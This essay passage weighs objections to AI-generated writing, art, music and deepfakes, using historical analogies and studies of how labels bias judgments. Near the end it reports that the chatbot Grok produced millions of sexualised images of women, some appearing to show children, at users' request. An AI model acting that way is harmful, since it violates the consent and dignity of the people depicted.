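A **condolence note** is the case where the share of words the sender didn't write matters least in itself. Someone else writes nearly all the words in a printed card, and hardly anyone wants to abolish cards. If a vicar suggested a sentence to the sender, that share would rise and the widow wouldn't mind. She cares whether the sender thought about her husband, and she would welcome more of that thought, so her concern passes the reversal test when it is stated in those terms. The objection that the sender misled her still holds if the note implies effort he didn't make. The signalling objection also holds, because it concerns what all the other notes are worth. The charge of insincerity applies only to senders who don't mean what they sent. Sameness hardly matters, since people have written "so sorry for your loss" for generations.

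Nobody expects heartfelt prose in a **job application**. Applicants used templates and paid advisers before AI, and employers would have been glad of less of both, so their objection to AI also passes the test for status quo bias. The signalling objection is strongest here and has the best evidence. An applicant who uses AI also misleads the employer if the job involves writing. One participant in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) thought that an admissions officer had a right to know whether an applicant could spell and structure a sentence. Employers can set a short supervised task instead, which takes more of their time but is fairer to beginners than relying on reviews.

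The objection about skill applies mainly to school essays. Pupils write them to learn, and a pupil who has AI write one misses the practice. Teachers would also be happy if parents and private tutors wrote less of their pupils' homework, so they aren't objecting out of attachment to the present level of help. They still want pupils to get some help, such as comments on a draft. Bastani's experiment suggests that the kind of help matters more than the amount. The worry that AI makes essays more alike is also reasonable, since pupils are supposed to be finding out what they think.

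Objections to using AI for routine emails mostly fail. Someone who objects to AI drafting a message that moves a meeting to Thursday would have to explain why emails had the right amount of stock phrasing before AI, and few people want colleagues to think up original alternatives to "kind regards". The reader learns when the meeting is, which is all she wanted, though the sender still has to check that the day is correct.

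But an email that is routine for the sender may not be routine for the reader. A teacher may send thirty messages about pupils' progress in an evening, but each parent reads only one. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) points out that the teacher speaks for the school and has to answer for the judgment in the message. If a parent takes the message to mean that somebody has noticed how her son is doing, and nobody has, she has the same complaint as the widow.

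## Pictures, music and video made by AI

A condolence note is meant for one reader, but a song on the radio is for anybody. The listener who stopped enjoying a song when he learned that it had no singer never thought the singer had him in mind, so he can't make the widow's complaint. He might still object that a generated song isn't art, that nobody felt anything while making it, that such songs will crowd out the ones people write, or that a company built its program from musicians' work without paying them. He might also resent the station for letting him imagine a singer. If the program had copied a real woman's voice, he might object on her behalf.

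People made some of these complaints about photographs and gramophone records, so we can look at what happened next.

### What photography did to painters

In his review of the Paris Salon of 1859, the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography a refuge for failed painters who were too untalented or too lazy to finish their studies. He was happy for it to record crumbling buildings and help astronomers, but he thought it would ruin art if people let it take the place of imagination. He also sat for portraits by his friend Nadar, whose photographs now hang in museums.

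Baudelaire was right that a camera imagines nothing, but a photographer chooses the subject, the light and the moment. People who generate pictures make choices too. Someone who types "sunset over Paris" and keeps the first result has chosen very little, while someone who spends a week generating, rejecting and repainting has chosen a lot. "It isn't art" could be true of the first picture and false of the second. Either way, saying that a picture isn't art doesn't mean it harms anyone, since a real sunset isn't art and nobody is worse off for watching one.

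Photography did harm some painters. Before it arrived, families carried miniatures, tiny painted portraits that served much like later snapshots. They made up 114 of the 384 portraits at the Royal Academy's London exhibition in 1812, according to the Royal Academy Chronicle. Quennell (1982), in *The English Miniature*, counts more than two hundred, by some thirty artists, in the first year of Queen Victoria's reign. Commercial photographers set up in London a few years later. In 1846 a critic predicted in The Spectator's *Photographic Miniatures* that photography would never supersede "portrait-painting of the highest class". He was right about that class of painting, but by the late 1850s miniatures had become rare at the Academy, and many miniaturists were making a living by tinting photographs, as Lester recounts in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*.

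Miniature painting later recovered. Enthusiasts founded a society for it in 1896, and its annual exhibition now shows around 700 works. The recovery came too late for a miniaturist who was forty in 1850. Meanwhile, millions of people who could never have afforded a miniature acquired photographs of their children. Defenders of AI art are right that painting survived photography, but some painters' careers did not.

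### What recording did to musicians

In a magazine article, *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, the American bandleader and march composer John Philip Sousa (1906) complained that phonographs and player pianos played "without variation, without soul". He asked whether the national chest would shrink, and predicted that children would stop practising, that amateurs and their teachers would disappear, and that mothers would put babies to sleep by machine.

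The complaint about soul was weak against the phonograph, because a record of a soprano is still a soprano singing. It is stronger against a generated song, which has no performer. But Sousa's own example shows that the complaint is hard to define. He wrote that a nightingale's song is delightful because the nightingale herself sings it, while a boy who imitates one on a penny whistle gets sent to bed. The philosopher Immanuel Kant described a similar case in 1790, in which an innkeeper hides a boy in the bushes to imitate a nightingale and the guests can't bear the sound once they find out. The guests wanted a nightingale, even though the boy had more human feeling than the bird. So people cared about where a sound came from long before anyone could record one, and they didn't always want a human soul behind it.

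Sousa was wrong about amateurs, who still fill choirs and school bands, though he was probably right that families would sing less at home. Professionals lost the most, after sound films arrived in 1927. Silent films had needed live music, and the writer Dror Poleg estimates that about 24,000 musicians worked in North American cinemas that year. By 1930 some 7,200 of them had lost their jobs. The Depression may account for some of the loss, but cinemas with soundtracks no longer needed live musicians. Hanssen (2020), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, found that the change to sound also ended many more acting careers than usual, among minor actors as well as stars.

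Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* describes how the musicians' union responded with advertisements showing a sinister robot. The advertisements made a poor argument, because audiences liked the talkies. The union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, made a better one when it told the *New York Times* that it was seeking work for people whom theatres had dismissed to increase profits, not fighting canned music.

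Sousa also objected that companies were selling recordings of his marches without paying him. An appeal court had just ruled that a piano roll was not a copy of the music. Warfield (2009) notes in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"* that modern writers often call him a hypocrite because his own band made many recordings. But wanting payment for recordings is consistent with making them. In 1909 Congress addressed his complaint about payment, though not his worries about soul, by giving composers two cents for each copy of a recorded song.

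### Artists' income now

The Playground's *Listeners disapproving of AI Music, study finds* reports that the streaming service Deezer receives about 75,000 fully AI-made songs a day, nearly 44% of new uploads. But Deezer has put their share of streams at 1% to 3%, and it considers most of those streams fraudulent. Where a service divides a fixed pool of money by streams, songs with 2% of the streams take about 2% of the money. The larger danger is to new musicians, whom listeners have to find among all the other uploads. That is more a reason for services to label and filter generated songs, as Deezer does, than a reason for people not to make them.

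Illustrators have more to fear, because a client who needs one picture for a leaflet may accept a generated one. The economist Ozge Demirci and colleagues found that after image generators appeared, postings for image-making jobs on a large freelance site fell by about 17% compared with jobs that AI could not easily do. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to AI. The survey is weaker evidence than the job postings, since people who had lost work were probably more likely to respond, but both suggest that illustrators are losing work to AI. Image generators have improved a great deal since then.

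AI has harmed these illustrators, but that doesn't settle whether it should exist. Photography harmed miniature painters, and few people think the Victorians should have banned cameras. When a new technology harms a few people during a transition, the usual answer is to help them, though nobody did much to help in 1850 or 1930.

An important difference between photography and AI is that nobody needed miniature portraits to build a camera, whereas companies trained image and music generators on the work of people who now compete with them, mostly without asking. The firm that sold Sousa's marches without paying him is a closer precedent than photography. Painters have always learned from other people's pictures for free, as defenders of the training point out, but a student who learns from an illustrator can't then supply all of her clients at once for a few pence each.

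The courts have not settled whether companies may train AI on creative work without consent. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company later agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion. That October, Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the song generator Udio, and the two companies agreed to build a licensed service. AI companies can evidently pay rights holders, so the objection to training without consent applies to how they built these tools, not to generated music itself.

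### The same work under a different label

Artists have more to fear from AI because audiences don't insist on human work when nobody tells them who made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to say which of 50 pictures were made by humans. The median person got 60% right, and the two pictures most often chosen as favourites were both AI-made. Of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and only a fifth of those realised it. The results show that people can sincerely dislike AI art and still love examples of it. The figures don't apply to every image online, because the participants were readers of one blog and the organiser had chosen difficult pictures.

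Labels can have a substantial effect on how much people like a picture. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), showed 60 Chinese students 80 paintings. AI had made all of them, but half carried an invented painter's name. The students liked that half more, by a reported 0.73 standard deviations. (The usual formula for one group of people rating both sets gives about 0.5.) A separate group who saw no labels rated the two halves alike.

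Most effects are smaller. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the experiments on visual art and found that an AI label had small effects on basic visual impressions and on liking and emotion, and a moderate effect on meaning, which includes judgments of skill and creativity. The bias was weaker among younger people. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) adds that it was stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries.

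Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments with about 27,000 people, in which disclosing AI use lowered ratings of stories and poems by an average of 6.2%. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers tried to remove this penalty by changing the plot, giving the program a name and a gender, and having people read about its emotional abilities, but none of these reliably helped.

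The work itself can affect ratings more than the label does. In an experiment from *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), readers scored poems out of seven. Chen and colleagues calculate that readers rated poems 0.81 points higher when told that poets had written them than when told that AI had. But among readers who were told nothing about who wrote the poems, the AI's poems scored 1.12 points higher than the poets'.

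Labels can also reverse a preference. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had 556 people compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4 and choose which better matched a given style. They chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels. Thirteen AI models showed two and a half times as much bias towards passages labelled as human on the same task, presumably because they had learned it from human writing.

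The results for music are mixed. ProMarket (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners preferred the AI songs, but were less keen to hear them again or pay for them once they knew AI had made them. The effect came mainly from pop listeners. *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music study* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that people in Singapore felt more positive emotion when they thought AI had written a pop song. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which an AI label lowered ratings of classical music but not of electronic music, perhaps because people already expect electronic music to sound like a machine.

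### Bias, or caring who made it

The label effect shows prejudice in some judgments, because the work is the same and only the belief about it has changed. For example, changing a picture's caption doesn't make it less colourful, so a viewer who thinks it does is mistaken.

But people may also value something about a work that they can't see in it. A poem about a dead brother reads differently if the brother never existed. In 1937 experts hailed a painting of Christ at Emmaus as a masterpiece by Vermeer, and a Rotterdam museum hung it. When the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed in 1945 that he had painted it, people stopped admiring it, though the painting itself hadn't changed. They had wanted to look at something a genius made in the seventeenth century, and their change of mind had nothing to do with new technology.

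De Rooij's results fit both explanations. The largest effect was on meaning and skill, where knowing who made a picture is relevant, and the small effect on basic visual impressions looks like bias. Zhang and colleagues tested whether effort matters by telling students about an invented program, SuperPainter, which took 30 to 40 minutes to make each picture and had cost 500 million yuan to develop. They found that people judged paintings more favourably when they thought more effort had gone into them. That supports the idea that people care how a thing was made, though some of the effort in this case was only a computer's running time.

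Other results are harder to explain this way. In the writing experiments, people judged stories equally harshly whether they were written by AI alone or by a person using AI as a tool. Anyone who valued the human contribution should have given the person some credit. The participants seem to have reacted to the mention of AI, or to have assumed that the person did almost nothing.

People's spending also doesn't match their opinions. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4 and told half of them that AI had written it. The others believed it was by the novelist Jason Brown. Those told it was by AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they offered as much of their bonus money, and as many minutes of dull typing, to read the ending as the others did. This was true even of the 37% who said they would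 pay more for a human's story. They may have overestimated how much they cared about who wrote it, or they may have wanted to know what happened whatever they thought of the author. For music, a researcher at the University of Dayton suggests another explanation, that people like AI songs but don't want others to know.

De Rooij thinks the resistance may fade, as resistance to photography did, but some evidence points the other way. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that net interest in AI's use in music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, with a notable decline among young people. If people disliked these songs only because they were new, interest should have risen a little after six more months of hearing about them.

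If a radio listener enjoyed a melody before he learned that AI had made the song, he can't fairly call it dull afterwards. But if he also liked believing that a woman had lived through the break-up in the lyrics, he has suffered a real loss, and it isn't biased of him to mind. The station could have spared him the disappointment by telling him before it played the song.

### Fakes that deceive

Recordings also serve as evidence, and a false belief about the origin of evidence can do much more damage than spoiling a song. People are bad at spotting fakes. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers on detecting fake images, audio, video and text, and found that people's average accuracy was 55.5%, not clearly better than chance. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (2024) reports that people's accuracy can be close to chance even when they feel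 certain. In one music experiment, *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), about three-quarters of listeners thought a calm AI piece was by a human, and four-fifths thought the human piece was by AI.

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues to order the payments.

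Many people expected fakes to do similar damage to elections. Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The consultant behind it received a $6 million fine. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won easily. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, an aide to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán shared a generated video in which the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, seemed to promise pension cuts, but Magyar won the election.

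A victory doesn't show that a fake had no effect, because the candidate might have won by more without it. But the wider evidence suggests that the effects so far have been small. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024 and found that about half, such as translations of candidates' speeches, were not meant to deceive anyone. They also argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Four days before the British general election of 1924, the *Daily Mail* published a letter from a Soviet official, forged with only a typewriter, to embarrass the Labour government. People called that an outrage at the time, so the objection to election fakes is to lying to voters rather than to new software, and it would stand even if no fake ever changed a result.

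### Calling a true recording fake

Fakes can also help wrongdoers deny what they did. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. As people learn how easy it is to fake a recording, a politician caught on tape can more plausibly claim that the tape is fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was AI-made, although thousands of people had been there.

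Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a politician's scandal and then the politician's response. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or keeping quiet, among opponents as well as supporters. This worked when people had read about the scandal but largely failed when they had watched a video of it. The data come from 2020 to 2022, when convincing fake video was rare, so people had good reason to trust what they saw.

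An invented example shows why that might change. Suppose 2 in every 100 incriminating videos are fake, and politicians deny all the fakes and a fifth of the 98 real ones. They then deny about 22 videos, of which 2 (9%) are fake, so a denial is not very believable. If 30 in every 100 are fake, they deny 30 fakes and 14 real ones, and 68% of denials are true. Real videos have then lost most of their value as evidence because of fakes that other people made, just as a careful letter loses value when other people use AI to write theirs. This harms people who only film real events, as well as voters who need to know what happened.

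### Sexual images of real people

In 2012 Noelle Martin, an 18-year-old Australian, searched for a photograph of herself online and found her face on pornographic pictures. Strangers had taken photographs from social media and altered them with ordinary editing software. She spent years asking websites to remove the pictures and campaigned for a law against making them. AI has since made such fakes more realistic, and quicker and cheaper to produce, but her complaint that strangers had turned her into sexual material without her agreement would be the same whatever tool they had used.

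This objection rests on the lack of consent, not on unease about AI or on anybody being fooled. Labelling the picture "AI-generated" would remove the deception, but a woman whose colleagues are passing it round would hardly feel that the problem was solved. If an actress licenses her likeness for an erotic film, a viewer may still disapprove, but the actress has not suffered what Martin did.

Non-consensual deepfake pornography is common. A 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace found that it made up 96% of the deepfake videos the company could find online. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been targeted this way or threatened with it. In a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, the child-protection group Thorn found that 6% had been targets. A few careless answers can greatly inflate survey figures for something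 rare, but surveys also miss people who don't know that such pictures of them exist.

AI tools can also produce these images in very large numbers. Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs the women had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition covered people in swimwear as well as nudity, but the women in the photographs had not agreed to either.

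Researchers have studied the effects of sharing real intimate photographs for longer than they have studied fakes. In a survey of 3,044 American adults, Yanet Ruvalcaba and Asia Eaton found that about one in twelve had been victims, and that the women among them reported worse mental health and more physical symptoms than other women. The survey can't show whether the abuse or the poor health came first. The cause is clearer in some individual cases. After a fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread in 2018, along with her phone number, strangers sent her demands for sex and she went to hospital with palpitations. She has described censoring herself afterwards.

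In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to. It covers real images and realistic fakes, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. Its definition of a fake includes images made with AI or any other technology, so those made with the editing software that Martin's tormentors used would count. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. Civil liberties groups worry that platforms will take down lawful pictures because they have no time to check, and that people will send false requests to silence critics. This is a fair criticism of the removal rule, though not a defence of the images,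 and a penalty for dishonest requests would help.

The Act punishes people for publishing such images but not for creating them. In England and Wales, creating such an image of an adult without consent, or asking somebody else to, has also been a crime since February 2026. The European Union has told its member states to criminalise sharing these fakes by June 2027, and in May 2026 its negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that make them.

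The American and English laws differ over a man who makes a fake of a colleague, keeps it on his phone and never shows anyone. If she never finds out, he may not have made her life any worse, but most people would say he had wronged her. Someone could reply that imagining the same scene wouldn't be a crime. But other people could see the fake if he lost his phone, and she has no say in how well he looks after it.
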